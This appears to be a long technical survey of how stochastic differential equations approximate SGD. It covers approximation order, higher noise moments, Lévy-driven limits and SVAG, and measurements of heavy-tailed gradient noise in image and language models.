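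The next term of the Taylor expansion contains κ₃. It contributes −η³κ₃u‴/(6B²) per step, which adds up to order Tη²κ₃/B² over the whole run, the same order as the error the theorem allows. Skewness could therefore have a visible effect at a practical learning rate without contradicting the theorem. An order-3 approximation would also have to match the third moment.

Li, Tai and E do not closely estimate the constant in their error bound. It depends on the test function, the training time, the number of parameters and the smoothness of the loss, so a practitioner can't use the theorem to work out which learning rate is small enough for a given network. The proof also excludes heavy tails by assuming that the noise variance is finite and that the gradients of single examples vary smoothly with the parameters, at a rate whose moments are all finite. Even with a finite dataset, a few very large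 gradients can make the constant large.

### What an order-1 approximation proves

The Gaussian SDE without the drift correction is an order-1 approximation. To prove order 1, the same argument needs one moment fewer. The mean step has to match, but the second moment only has to be of order η². A model can therefore have the wrong covariance and still be an order-1 approximation, just as the order-2 proof allows the wrong third moment.

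Ankirchner and Perko (2024), in *A Comparison of Continuous-Time Approximations to Stochastic Gradient Descent*, point out that plain gradient flow, which has no noise, is also an order-1 approximation to SGD, as is an SDE with practically any smooth diffusion term. Being an order-1 approximation is therefore no reason to prefer the particular diffusion term in the Gaussian SDE.

A better argument comes from the size of the leading error, which Ankirchner and Perko calculate. Let v(x, t) be the value of the test function that gradient flow reaches at time T if it starts from x at time t. The average outcomes of SGD and gradient flow differ by

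η ∫ [φ + ½ tr(∇²v · Σ/B)] dt + terms of order η²,

where the integral follows the gradient-flow path from 0 to T. The function φ depends on the mean gradient and contains the error from finite steps. For the Gaussian SDE the trace term vanishes and φ remains. The diffusion term thus corrects an error of order η, while κ₃ first matters at order η². This is a real reason to model the covariance before the skewness. It doesn't guarantee that the Gaussian SDE is closer to SGD than gradient flow is, because φ and the trace term can have opposite signs and partly cancel.

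Ankirchner and Perko show such a cancellation in linear regression. Suppose a feature z has mean zero and variance 1, the target is θ\*z plus an independent error of variance σ², and SGD fits θ by squared loss on fresh data. The gradient of a single example then has variance

(K − 1)(θ − θ\*)² + σ²,

where K is the average of z⁴. This is the feature's kurtosis without the usual subtraction of 3, so K = 3 for a Gaussian feature. One can model the noise with this varying strength, or hold it constant at σ², its value at the minimum. Let θ₀ be the starting point and q = Te^(−2T)(θ₀ − θ\*)². To first order in η, the expected loss of SGD minus that of the model is

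−½ηq for varying noise,

((K − 1)/(2B) − ½)ηq for constant noise.

The −½ term comes from the finite steps, which reduce the loss slightly faster than the continuous path does. The (K − 1)/(2B) term comes from the extra noise far from the minimum, which slows the reduction. The constant-noise model leaves out both effects, and they offset each other. The varying-noise model includes the extra noise but keeps the full error from ignoring the finite steps. For an exponentially distributed feature shifted to have mean zero, K is 9, and the errors in units of ηq are as follows.

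| Batch size B | Error with varying noise | Error with constant noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 32 | −0.5 | −0.375 |

The more detailed noise model is more accurate than the constant-noise model only for batches smaller than (K − 1)/2, which is 4 here. With a Gaussian feature the threshold is 1, so the constant-noise model is never worse. Gradient flow has the same error as the constant-noise model plus ησ²(1 − e^(−2T))/(4B), and it is more accurate than both SDEs only for large batches. The longer SGD fluctuates around the minimum, the larger the batch must be. Ankirchner and Perko simulated six settings, with at least a hundred million runs for each estimate, and the rankings matched the predictions. The order-2 SDE was the most accurate model in all six.

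The kurtosis in this result is that of the feature z. It affects SGD through the covariance of the gradient noise, because the gradient contains z² and its variance therefore contains z⁴. The noise's own κ₃ and κ₄ do not affect the result, since the expected value of a quadratic loss depends only on the mean and variance of θ. Ankirchner and Perko warn that their ranking does not easily carry over to non-quadratic losses.

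### The higher moments one by one

The proof by Li, Tai and E puts all the higher moments into a single remainder. The Kramers–Moyal expansion, a series from statistical physics, lists them separately. Let p_k(x) be the distribution of the parameter after k steps, over many runs of SGD. Ignashin and colleagues write the change in one step as

p_{k+1} = Σ_{m≥0} (η^m/m!) ∂^m/∂x^m (M_m p_k),

where M_m is the average m-th power of the mini-batch gradient at x. The formula follows from a Taylor expansion of a test function's average after the step, followed by integration by parts. It requires independent batches and finite moments. Its second-order term contains M₂ = L′² + Σ/B. The L′² in it is the squared mean step. In their toy model with random slopes and curvatures, it accounts for the difference between the variance at which SGD settles and the one that the Gaussian SDE predicts.

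A continuous-time version is easier to compare with the SDE. In *Shift-Curvature, SGD, and Generalization*, Bradley, Gomez-Uribe and Vuyyuru (2021) look for a continuous process whose change over one step has the same distribution as SGD's. They divide the step into N short, independent pieces. Cumulants of independent pieces add, so each piece must have 1/N of the step's cumulants. For very short pieces, moments and cumulants are nearly equal. For example, the second moment is the variance plus the squared mean, and the squared mean becomes negligible because it is proportional to 1/N², while the variance is proportional to 1/N. The moments of the continuous process per unit of time are therefore proportional to the cumulants of the SGD step.

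The batch rule from the first section supplies those cumulants. For a step of −η times the mini-batch gradient, the m-th cumulant is (−η)^m κ_m/B^(m−1). One step takes η units of training time, so dividing by η gives the rate, and the distribution follows

∂p/∂t = Σ_{m≥1} (1/m!) (η/B)^(m−1) ∂^m/∂x^m (κ_m p).

The κ_m are the cumulants of a single example's gradient, so κ₁ is L′ and κ₂ is Σ. The terms with m = 1 and m = 2 form the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how the distribution changes under the Gaussian SDE. The Gaussian model drops the terms with m ≥ 3. With η = 0.1 and B = 10, the factors (η/B)^(m−1) for the first four terms are 1, 0.01, 0.0001 and 0.000001.

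Bradley and colleagues give two conditions for the Gaussian model to be accurate. The gradient distribution must change little during one step, and the third and later terms must be small. A small η/B satisfies the second condition unless the higher cumulants are very large. The first condition requires a small η, whatever the batch size. The Gaussian model can therefore fail even when η/B is small, if the batch size and learning rate are both very large.

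There is a catch in calling η/B "small", because its value depends on the units in which one measures the parameters. A valley of the loss provides a natural scale. Take the loss ½hx² and gradient noise with the same distribution everywhere. When the left side of the equation is zero, the parameter distribution has settled, and its shape is

skewness = −0.94 · √(ηh/B) · (skewness of a single example's gradient),

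excess kurtosis = (ηh/B) · (excess kurtosis of a single example's gradient).

Dropping the higher moments is justified only when ηh/B is small. For noise with the toy dataset's skewness of 1.5, and with h = 1 and η = 0.1, the parameter distribution has a skewness of about −0.45 at B = 1 and −0.11 at B = 16. The distribution keeps more of the noise's shape in sharper directions, where h is larger. In a direction with ηh close to 2, the edge of stability, only a large batch can make ηh/B small, although the continuous-time formulas are no longer precise there.

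### Pawula's theorem and the need for jumps

If two terms of the series are too few, adding only the third doesn't help, because the result is not a probability distribution. For any random quantity, the square of the average cube is at most the average square times the average fourth power. Applied to the change in a random process over a very short time, this means that the square of the series' third coefficient can't exceed the second coefficient times the fourth. Stopping the series after the third term makes the fourth coefficient zero, so the third must be zero as well.

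The same inequality with higher powers shows that a nonzero fourth coefficient requires a nonzero sixth, a nonzero sixth requires a nonzero eighth, and so on. R. F. Pawula proved in 1967 that the series for a random process either stops by the second term or has infinitely many nonzero terms.

In every distribution, the squared skewness is at most the excess kurtosis plus 2. The noise in the toy dataset is exactly at this limit, since its skewness is 1.5, its excess kurtosis is 0.25, and 1.5² = 2.25. Keeping its κ₃ but setting κ₄ to zero would require a distribution with skewness 1.5 and excess kurtosis 0, which cannot exist. An equation cut after the third term therefore produces negative "probabilities". Over many steps these become small and are confined to one tail, but they never disappear completely.

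A truncated series can still predict averages well. For instance, one can use κ₃ to calculate how skewness shifts the mean path of training. However, one can't treat the truncated equation as a process and simulate training runs from it.

A continuous-time process must have jumps to keep the skewness of the noise. Over a short time dt, Brownian motion moves by about √dt, so the m-th moment of its change is of order dt^(m/2), which is negligible compared with dt when m is above 2. *Introduction to Stochastic Differential Equations for Generative Machine Learning* (2026) derives the full series of moment terms and shows that only two survive for processes driven by Brownian motion. By contrast, jumps of size J occurring at rate λ add λJ^m dt to the m-th moment, which is of order dt for every m.

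Such a process is easy to build for SGD. Training examples arrive at random times, at an average rate of B/η per unit of training time, and each arrival moves the parameter by −η/B times that example's gradient. The m-th moment of the change per unit of time is then (η/B)^(m−1) times the average m-th power of the gradient, up to sign, so the weights are the same as before. However, the random timing replaces the cumulants with raw moments and so adds variance that SGD doesn't have. Schmid and Murray keep the update times fixed because, with random times, even full-batch gradient descent would end up at different places in different runs.

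### A loss with Poisson gradients

Every weight in the series depends on η and B only through their ratio. The linear scaling rule keeps this ratio fixed, so it preserves all the terms, including those the Gaussian model drops. The rule can therefore hold even when the Gaussian SDE is wrong.

Li, Malladi and Arora prove this with the example from the first section, in which every gradient is a Poisson count with mean 1. Let Z(s) be a Poisson count with mean s. Independent Poisson counts sum to a Poisson count, so the sum of B gradients has the same distribution as Z(B), and the mini-batch gradient has the same distribution as Z(B)/B.

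Now follow the linear scaling rule and use a learning rate of ηB with a batch of B. One step moves the parameter by

−ηB · Z(B)/B = −ηZ(B).

Let T stand here for the number of examples in the whole run, so that there are T/B steps. Starting from zero, SGD ends at

−η · (sum of T/B independent copies of Z(B)) = −ηZ(T).

The batch size has cancelled, and the end point has the same distribution for every B that divides T. The rule is exact.

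For every batch size, the Gaussian SDE for this problem has a normally distributed end point with mean −ηT and variance η²T. SGD's end point has the same mean and variance, but its skewness is −1/√T rather than zero. At T = 4, which SGD can reach in four steps of one example, two steps of two or one step of four, SGD ends at −10η or below in 0.8% of runs, against 0.13% for the Gaussian model. The Gaussian model also ends above zero in 2.3% of runs, which is impossible for SGD because no gradient is negative.

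Li, Malladi and Arora split the gap between the SDE and SGD into two parts by comparing each with noisy gradient descent. The SDE differs from noisy gradient descent by the discretisation error, while SGD differs from it because of the shape of the noise. In the Poisson example, the slope and the noise are the same everywhere, so the discretisation error is exactly zero and the whole gap comes from the noise's higher moments.

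This result is consistent with the central limit theorem. A larger batch makes each step closer to Gaussian, with skewness falling as 1/√B, but under linear scaling it also leaves fewer steps to average over, and the two effects cancel. The gap closes as T grows, because a longer run adds up more examples. So the success of linear scaling in an experiment is not evidence that the noise is Gaussian or that the Gaussian SDE is accurate.

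### The limit under linear scaling is a Lévy-driven SDE

Li, Malladi and Arora allow fractions of a training example, so the batch size can go below one. Otherwise, linear scaling would put a lower limit on the learning rate, and one could object that the example proves little, since no one expects a continuous model to match steps of a fixed size perfectly. They assume that the noise is infinitely divisible, which means that for every whole number l, a draw of the noise has the same distribution as a sum of l independent, smaller draws. The Gaussian has this property, and so does the Poisson distribution, because a count with mean 1 is the sum of l counts with mean 1/l.

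With such noise, one can split each SGD step into l smaller steps, each with its own share of the noise, and let l grow. The discretisation error disappears. In the limit, SGD follows a Lévy-driven SDE,

dX_t = −∇L(X_t) dt − ησ(X_t) dZ_{t/η}.

Z is a Lévy process, a random path whose changes over separate time spans are independent, with a distribution that depends only on the length of the span. The matrix σ(X) sets the strength of the noise at each point. Brownian motion is the Lévy process without jumps. In the Poisson example, Z is a Poisson count minus its mean, so it drifts steadily down and jumps up by one at random times. The limit agrees with the Gaussian SDE only if the original noise was exactly Gaussian. The limit can have jumps even if the noise has finite variance and no heavy tails.

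The gap stays open however large l becomes because this splitting doesn't change the total third cumulant over the run. Each small step has 1/l of the original step's third cumulant, and there are l times as many steps. If the noise is symmetric, the third cumulant is zero, but Li, Malladi and Arora note that the same problem then appears in the fourth.

No real dataset satisfies the assumption of infinite divisibility exactly. A finite dataset has a largest and a smallest gradient at any fixed parameter value, so its gradient noise is bounded, and bounded noise is never infinitely divisible unless it is constant. By the inequality behind Pawula's theorem, κ₃² can't exceed κ₂κ₄ for infinitely divisible noise, but in the toy dataset κ₃² is 144 and κ₂κ₄ is 16. Without infinite divisibility, the series by Bradley and colleagues need not describe an actual process, even with all its terms. The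 Lévy-driven SDE is therefore an idealisation, like the Gaussian SDE. The gap in the Poisson example doesn't depend on an idealisation, because it exists at every whole batch size.

### An algorithm that does converge to the Gaussian SDE

To test whether the Gaussian SDE describes a real network, researchers must simulate it at the learning rate they use in training. The standard method takes many tiny steps of noisy gradient descent, each requiring the full gradient and the noise covariance, which is far too much computation for a large network. Shrinking the learning rate of ordinary SGD at a fixed batch size doesn't help, because it changes η/B and therefore the SDE. Shrinking the learning rate and batch size together leads to the Lévy-driven limit.

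Li, Malladi and Arora found a cheap alternative, Stochastic Variance Amplified Gradient (SVAG). It divides the learning rate by a whole number l and takes l times as many steps. In each step it draws two independent batches and follows the gradient of a weighted sum of their losses, with weights

(1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2.

For l = 1 the weights are 1 and 0, which gives ordinary SGD. For larger l the second weight is negative, so the algorithm combines gradient descent on the first batch's loss with gradient ascent on the second's.

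The weights add up to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged. Their squares add up to l, which makes the noise variance of each gradient l times as large. A step of size η/l then has noise variance (η/l)² · lΣ/B = η²Σ/(lB), and l such steps together add up to η²Σ/B, the same as one step of SGD. The Gaussian SDE is therefore the same for every l.

The cubes of the weights add up to (3l − 1)/2. Over l steps, the third cumulant of the noise is that of one SGD step multiplied by

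l · (1/l³) · (3l − 1)/2 = (3l − 1)/(2l²),

which shrinks roughly as 3/(2l). The same calculation for the fourth cumulant gives (l² + 2l − 1)/(2l³).

| l | Weights of the two batches | Variance | Third cumulant | Fourth cumulant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 1.37 and −0.37 | 100% | 62.5% | 43.8% |
| 8 | 2.44 and −1.44 | 100% | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| 32 | 4.47 and −3.47 | 100% | 4.6% | 1.7% |

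For large l, SVAG replaces the noise of one SGD step with a weighted sum of the noise from 2l independent batches, with weights of about ±1/√(2l). As in the central limit theorem, this scaling keeps the variance fixed while the sum becomes Gaussian. Half the weights are negative, so most of the remaining skewness cancels. If all the weights were positive, the third cumulant would fall only as 1/√(2l).

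Li, Malladi and Arora prove that SVAG's average outcomes differ from those of the Gaussian SDE by at most a constant times 1/l. The proof uses the same hybrid paths as the one by Li, Tai and E, but it keeps the learning rate η of the original algorithm fixed and lets l grow. The third moment of each small step is of order 1/l², so the sum over all the steps goes to zero as l grows. Under linear scaling, the third moment would be of order 1/l and the sum would not go to zero.

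SVAG needs about 2l times as much computation as SGD for the same training time, so the test is practical for moderate l. Training a network with l = 1 and again with larger l shows whether the result changes as SVAG moves from SGD towards its Gaussian SDE; a later section reports the findings. However, raising l removes the discretisation error and the higher moments of the noise at the same time. If the result changes, we also have to train with noisy gradient descent to find out which of the two was responsible.

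## What mini-batch noise looks like in real networks

The Gaussian model is a good approximation if the higher cumulants of real gradient noise are small, but it can fail badly if the noise has a tail index below 2. Researchers who have measured the noise since 2019 have reached opposite conclusions, partly because they measured different things. In image classifiers, the evidence suggests that the noise has finite variance but is clearly non-Gaussian at small batch sizes. The noise in language models seems to have heavier tails, but the published tail indices are unreliable.

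### The first tail-index estimates

Şimşekli and colleagues assumed that every coordinate of the noise vector follows a symmetric α-stable distribution with the same α. Under this assumption, α determines how fast sums of the noise grow. Adding K independent draws makes the distribution K^(1/α) times as wide. Sums of 100 draws are therefore 10 times as wide as a single draw if α = 2, and 100 times as wide if α = 1. The estimator inverts this relationship:

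1/α = (average of log|sum| − average of log|single value|) / log K.

To collect enough values, they split the training set into disjoint batches, computed the noise vector of each batch and joined the vectors into one long list. They then cut the list into groups, with K close to the square root of the list's length. For a network with a million parameters, the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and a batch size of 500, the list has 100 million entries and each group has 10,000. The estimator was accurate on synthetic stable data with independent entries.

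They applied it to fully connected networks with 2 to 10 layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and to the convolutional network AlexNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Late in training, the estimates were between 1.1 and 1.2 for the fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, and between 1.0 and 1.1 for AlexNet once it was wide enough to perform reasonably well. On MNIST, larger networks had lower estimates.

The most surprising result was that the batch size hardly changed the estimate in the fully connected networks. If single-example noise has a finite variance, larger batches should bring the noise closer to a Gaussian and the estimate closer to 2, so this seemed to be strong evidence for infinite variance.

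Şimşekli and colleagues also plotted the length of AlexNet's noise vector across batches and found a much wider histogram than a Gaussian model gave. However, the width of the histogram for Gaussian noise depends on the covariance. If the noise has a million independent coordinates with equal variance, its length varies by only about 0.07% around the mean. If nearly all the variance lies in one direction, the length varies by about 76%. A wide histogram is therefore evidence against independent coordinates with equal variance, but not necessarily against Gaussian noise.

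### Normality tests along random directions

Later in 2019, Panigrahi, Goyal and colleagues tested whether the noise was Gaussian without assuming a stable distribution (*Non-Gaussianity of Stochastic Gradient Noise*). Every 100 training steps, they froze the network and drew 1,000 independent batches. A Gaussian vector has a Gaussian projection onto every direction, so they projected the noise vectors onto 1,000 random directions and applied two standard normality tests, Shapiro–Wilk and Anderson–Darling, to the 1,000 values along each direction.

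The experiments used several image classifiers, with and without normalisation layers, trained on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. For ResNet18, the noise looked Gaussian throughout training at a batch size of 4,096 and never looked Gaussian at 32. At 256 it looked Gaussian early in training but not later. The other networks behaved similarly. As a check, the same tests confidently rejected Gaussianity for artificial stable noise with α between about 0.2 and 1.8.

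This pattern is hard to reconcile with infinite variance. The gradient from a batch of 4,096 is the average of the gradients from 128 batches of 32, and averaging stable noise changes its width but not its shape. If the noise at 32 were stable with α = 1.1, the noise at 4,096 would be too. Noise with finite cumulants would instead lose 99% of its excess kurtosis between these two batch sizes. An excess kurtosis of 10 at a batch size of 32 would fall to 1.25 at 256 and 0.08 at 4,096. With 1,000 Gaussian samples, the measured excess kurtosis varies by about 0.15 by chance, so a test of this size would miss a value of 0.08.

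Projecting onto a random direction also mixes all the parameters, which can hide non-Gaussian noise in individual ones. Suppose a million parameters each have independent noise with equal variance and an excess kurtosis of 100. The projection onto a typical random direction has an excess kurtosis of only about 0.0003. The test is much better at detecting an unusual batch that changes many parameters at once. Panigrahi and colleagues say their result suggests, but does not prove, that the noise vector is Gaussian early in training.

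### How Gaussian noise gets a tail index of 1.2

If the noise is close to Gaussian at a batch size of 256, the way it was measured may explain why the estimator returned values near 1.1 at 500. In 2020, Xie and colleagues objected that Şimşekli and colleagues had measured the noise across parameters instead of across batches. This treats the noise in a million parameters from one batch as a million draws from the same distribution. Panigrahi and colleagues had raised a similar objection, that the coordinates are not independent and identically distributed. They added that the estimator has no guarantee for noise that doesn't follow a stable distribution.

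Li, Malladi and Arora turned the objection into a proof. Suppose the K values in a group are exactly Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1, and every pair of them has correlation ρ. Their sum is also Gaussian, with variance

K + K(K − 1)ρ = ρK² + (1 − ρ)K.

For a Gaussian with mean zero, the average of log|value| is the log of the standard deviation plus a constant. The constant is the same for the sum and for the single values, so it cancels, and the estimator returns on average

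1/α = log(ρK² + (1 − ρ)K) / (2 log K).

With ρ = 0 this gives α = 2, the correct value for a Gaussian. With ρ = 1 all the values in a group are equal, so the sum is K times as wide as one value and the estimator gives α = 1. As ρ rises from 0 to 1, the estimate falls continuously from 2 to 1. With groups of 10,000, as in the CIFAR-10 example, even weak correlations lower the estimate a lot.

| Correlation ρ between parameters | Width of the sum relative to one value | Estimated tail index |
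|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 0.0001 | 141 | 1.86 |
| 0.001 | 332 | 1.59 |
| 0.01 | 1,005 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 3,164 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1.00 |

In this example, the entries in each group come from a single batch's noise vector, so they are all computed from the same images. Some correlation between them is almost unavoidable, though positive and negative correlations can partly cancel in the sum.

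Unequal variances bias the estimate even without correlation. Suppose a group of 10,000 parameters has independent Gaussian noise, with standard deviation 1 for half of them and 0.001 for the other half. The noisier half determines the width of the sum, which is about 71. But the average of log|value| weights both halves equally, which corresponds to a typical width of only about 0.03. The estimator therefore measures a more than 2,000-fold increase in width and returns a tail index of 1.19.

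The same formula explains why the batch size made so little difference. A larger batch shrinks the noise in every parameter by the same factor, which leaves the correlations and the relative widths unchanged. This factor cancels when the estimator subtracts one average logarithm from the other. Even for perfectly Gaussian noise, the estimate would stay near 1.1 or 1.2 at every batch size, apart from a small effect from the choice of K.

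This means that the estimates are no evidence against Gaussian noise in these networks, though it doesn't prove that the noise was Gaussian. The changes in the estimate during training aren't evidence against it either. In a nine-layer network, the estimate fell quickly over about the first thousand steps and reached its lowest point as the accuracy suddenly dropped. Şimşekli and colleagues interpreted this as a jump of the kind that a Lévy-driven SDE allows, but a change in the correlations between parameters could also have shifted the estimate.

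### Fits to single parameters

One remedy is to look at each parameter's noise separately across many batches. Battash and Lindenbaum (2023), in *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, did this for 150 randomly chosen parameters in each of three ResNets, which they trained on the image dataset CINIC10 with a batch size of 400. For each parameter, they fitted a Gaussian and a stable distribution to the histogram of its noise.

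The results support part of the objection by Xie and colleagues. A stable distribution with one α for all parameters fitted worse than a Gaussian in all three networks, but one with a separate α for each parameter fitted better. In ResNet18, for instance, the squared error was 1.39 for the Gaussian, 1.55 for the shared α and 0.65 for separate αs, in the same units. So the noise differs between parameters, and pooling them was a mistake, but the noise in single parameters still looks non-Gaussian.

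A later and larger study, *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Battash, Wolf and Lindenbaum, 2024), examined about 10,000 parameters per model. The models included classifiers trained on 200,000 ImageNet images, CLIP (which matches images with captions) and the image generator Stable Diffusion. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Batch size | Error of Gaussian fit | Error of stable fit | Parameters better fitted by the stable distribution |
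|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-b2 | 32 | 0.0180 | 0.0009 | 99.7% |
| EfficientNet-b2 | 64 | 0.0108 | 0.0010 | 99.6% |
| ViT base | 32 | 0.0649 | 0.0066 | 99.7% |
| ViT base | 64 | 0.0458 | 0.0042 | 99.6% |
| CLIP base | 32 | 0.0038 | 0.0028 | 96.6% |
| CLIP base | 256 | 0.0040 | 0.0036 | 96.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | 4 | 0.0073 | 0.0068 | 94.9% |

In the ImageNet classifiers, the error of the Gaussian fit is often at least ten times that of the stable-distribution fit, so the noise of individual parameters at these batch sizes is clearly not Gaussian. In CLIP and Stable Diffusion, the stable distribution fits most parameters better, but the two errors are close.

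A better fit from the stable distribution is weaker evidence than it seems, because the Gaussian is the stable distribution with α = 2. Fitting α as well adds a parameter, so the stable distribution should fit at least as well as the Gaussian almost automatically. A fairer comparison would use a distribution with adjustable tails and a finite variance, such as Student's t with five degrees of freedom. The squared error of a histogram also depends mostly on its central part, where nearly all the data lie, whereas the far tail determines whether the variance is finite.

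The effect of batch size is also evidence against an exactly stable distribution. When Battash and colleagues doubled the batch size from 32 to 64, the Gaussian error fell by between 26% and 42% in all six ImageNet models. If the noise were stable, its shape would have stayed the same. CLIP doesn't show this fall, but its loss compares the examples in a batch with one another. Its gradient therefore isn't an average of single-example gradients, and the cumulant rule for batches doesn't directly apply.

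These results conflict with the normality tests less than they appear to. The tests also found non-Gaussian noise at a batch size of 32. At 256 and above, single parameters could still have noticeable skewness or kurtosis that averages out when a random projection combines all the network's parameters.

### What infinite variance means for a finite dataset

On a finite dataset, all moments of the mini-batch noise are finite at fixed parameters, so no measurement can show that its variance is infinite.

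The size of the dataset even puts a limit on the shape of the noise. For one parameter, n examples and a batch size of one,

|skewness| ≤ (n − 2)/√(n − 1),

excess kurtosis ≤ n − 5 + 1/(n − 1).

The noise reaches both limits when one example's gradient differs from all the others, which are identical. The toy dataset with gradients 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 is an example, and its skewness of 1.5 and excess kurtosis of 0.25 are the limits for n = 5. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, the limits are about 224 and 49,995. With a batch size of 500, drawn with replacement, they fall to about 10 and 100. Both are still far from the Gaussian value of zero, so finite moments alone don't justify the Gaussian model.

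An infinite-variance model of mini-batch noise can hold only over a limited range of scales, because the gradients of a finite dataset have finite variance. Suppose the single-example gradients in a dataset of 50,000 follow a power law with index 1.5 up to the largest one. The largest is then typically over a thousand times the size of an ordinary one, and a handful of examples supply most of the variance. Any particular example appears in only about 1% of batches of 500. A short stretch of training may therefore include none of the largest gradients, and the measured variance keeps rising as rarer examples are sampled. An infinite-variance model could describe such a stretch well.

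This version of the claim can be tested by checking whether the sample variance grows with the number of draws. With an index of 1.5, it should grow roughly as the cube root, so a thousand times as many draws should give about ten times the variance. Li, Malladi and Arora found no such growth in their image classifiers. The normality tests of Panigrahi and colleagues are also evidence against the claim. A batch of 4,096 contains any particular CIFAR-10 image only about 8% of the time, so if a few images accounted for most of the variance, the noise at this batch size would still look far from Gaussian.

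### Language models

The case for heavy tails is stronger in language models. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues estimated the variance of gradient noise for the image classifier ResNet50 and for BERT, an early language model trained on Wikipedia and books. The estimate settled as they added samples for ResNet50, but for BERT it had still not settled after ten million. This doesn't establish a power law, since very rare, large but bounded gradients would also keep the estimate moving. Even so, a variance that takes more than ten million samples to measure is a poor summary of the noise over a few thousand training steps.

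BERT is old and small by current standards. More recently, Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise*, measured the noise in nanoGPT, a compact implementation of GPT, on the web-text dataset C4. They plotted the noise of single parameters across batches, which avoids the pooling problem. They also made Q–Q plots, which compare the sorted measurements with those expected at the same ranks in a Gaussian sample. For the parameters they plotted, the measurements departed from the Gaussian line in a way they identify as heavy-tailed.

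The plots are of the network at initialisation, so they don't show how the noise looks later in training. Yu and colleagues estimated the tail index with the method of Şimşekli and colleagues, which Li, Malladi and Arora had shown to be flawed. The single-parameter plots are therefore better evidence than any tail index estimated this way.

Yu and colleagues also found that the size of the noise grew roughly in proportion to the size of the gradient, both at initialisation and after 4,000 steps, and that this trend was consistent across layers. Such noise can give the parameters heavy tails (see the section after next).

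### How rare tokens make the noise non-Gaussian

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A few tokens are extremely common and most are rare. They roughly follow Zipf's law, which says that the frequency of the r-th most common token is proportional to 1/r. Yu and colleagues attribute the heavy tails in language modelling to Zipf's law, though their experiments don't vary the token frequencies to test this.

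The mechanism is easiest to see in the input embedding, the table that gives each token its own vector of parameters. Apart from any sharing with the output layer, a token's vector receives a gradient only when that token occurs in the batch. Suppose every occurrence contributes the same amount and occurrences are independent. The gradient is then proportional to a count, which approximately follows a Poisson distribution. If the expected count per batch is c, then

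skewness = 1/√c and excess kurtosis = 1/c, up to the sign of the skewness.

The shape of the noise depends on how many times the token appears in a batch, regardless of the batch's total size. The nanoGPT runs used batches of 512 sequences of 512 tokens, or 262,144 tokens in total. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens that follows Zipf's law exactly, the noise has the following shape.

| Rank of the token | Expected count per batch | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
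|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 230 | 0.07 | 0.004 |
| 1,000 | 23 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| 50,000 | 0.46 | 1.47 | 2.2 |

Even in a batch of a quarter of a million tokens, the noise for four fifths of the vocabulary has a skewness above 0.66. Real text makes this worse because rare words come in clusters; an article that mentions an unusual surname once will probably mention it again. If a token always came in groups of ten, there would be a tenth as many independent arrivals, and the excess kurtosis would be ten times as large.

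The noise in the table is skewed but not heavy-tailed, because the probabilities of a Poisson distribution fall faster than any exponential. Pooling noise from different tokens could produce a power law. Under Zipf's law, the noise of the token with rank r has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√r, so the share of tokens whose standard deviation exceeds s falls as 1/s². A histogram that pools the whole embedding therefore looks like a power law with index 2, over a range of about 200 to 1, even if the noise in each parameter is exactly Gaussian.

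Rare tokens can affect the noise differently in parameters that all tokens share, such as those in the attention layers. The model predicts common tokens well, so they contribute small gradients, while a rare token that it fails to predict contributes a large one. This effect is limited at the output, because the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss with respect to the model's output scores has length at most √2 per token. Any longer tail in the parameter gradients must come from the layers in between, which can amplify the gradient of some inputs much more than others.

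### Fine-tuning a language model

Fine-tuning adapts a trained model to a smaller dataset, often with small batches, so one would expect its noise to be far from Gaussian. Sahin, Kaya and colleagues (2026) measured this noise in *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise*. They fine-tuned the language model Qwen3-4B on OpenBookQA, a set of 4,957 multiple-choice science questions, and a related vision-language model on 1,681 yes/no questions about medical images. They used a batch size of four and LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains small matrices added to it.

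At five points in training, they computed the full gradient and then the length of the noise vector for every batch in a partition of the dataset (1,239 batches for OpenBookQA and 420 for the medical images). They then fitted a one-sided stable distribution to the squared lengths. The fit gives an index β for the squared length, so the length has tail index 2β.

| Training step | Tail index, OpenBookQA | Tail index, medical images |
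|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 1,250 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2,500 | 0.40 | 1.16 |
| 3,750 | 1.21 | 1.46 |
| 5,000 | 1.67 | 1.94 |

Sahin and colleagues found that histograms of the measured lengths closely resembled histograms of samples from the fitted distribution, and took this as evidence of heavy tails. But they had restricted β to between 0.2 and 0.98, which kept the tail index between 0.4 and 1.96, so the fitted distribution would have had infinite variance whatever the data. Four of the ten fits ended at the lower limit for β, which usually means that the model doesn't describe the data well.

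An index below 1 would also make the average length of the noise infinite, but the paper's theory requires a finite average. At step 2,500 on OpenBookQA, the fitted distribution puts about 6% of noise vectors above a length of 1,000. The comparison wouldn't show whether this is realistic, because it included only synthetic values within the histogram's range. Since the histograms show lengths, a Gaussian with most of its variance in a few directions could also have produced a wide, lopsided shape.

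Their other measurement is more convincing because it doesn't depend on a fitted distribution. They picked 50 points along each training run and averaged the length of the noise over groups of 32 batches. In both models, the noise was larger at points further from the final parameters. The averages of higher powers of the length, up to the square, also generally grew with distance. A model with constant noise would not show this growth, but a Gaussian model whose covariance depends on the parameters could.

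### Differences between layers and stages of training

The formulas in the previous section depend on the skewness and kurtosis of the noise, but these studies mainly report test results, fit errors and tail indices, and give only indirect information about individual layers. Battash and Lindenbaum show histograms for one parameter in each of the first two layers of ResNet34, and both are far from Gaussian. Battash and colleagues found that the fitted α varies widely between parameters of the same network, so a single number for a whole network, or even a layer, could be misleading.

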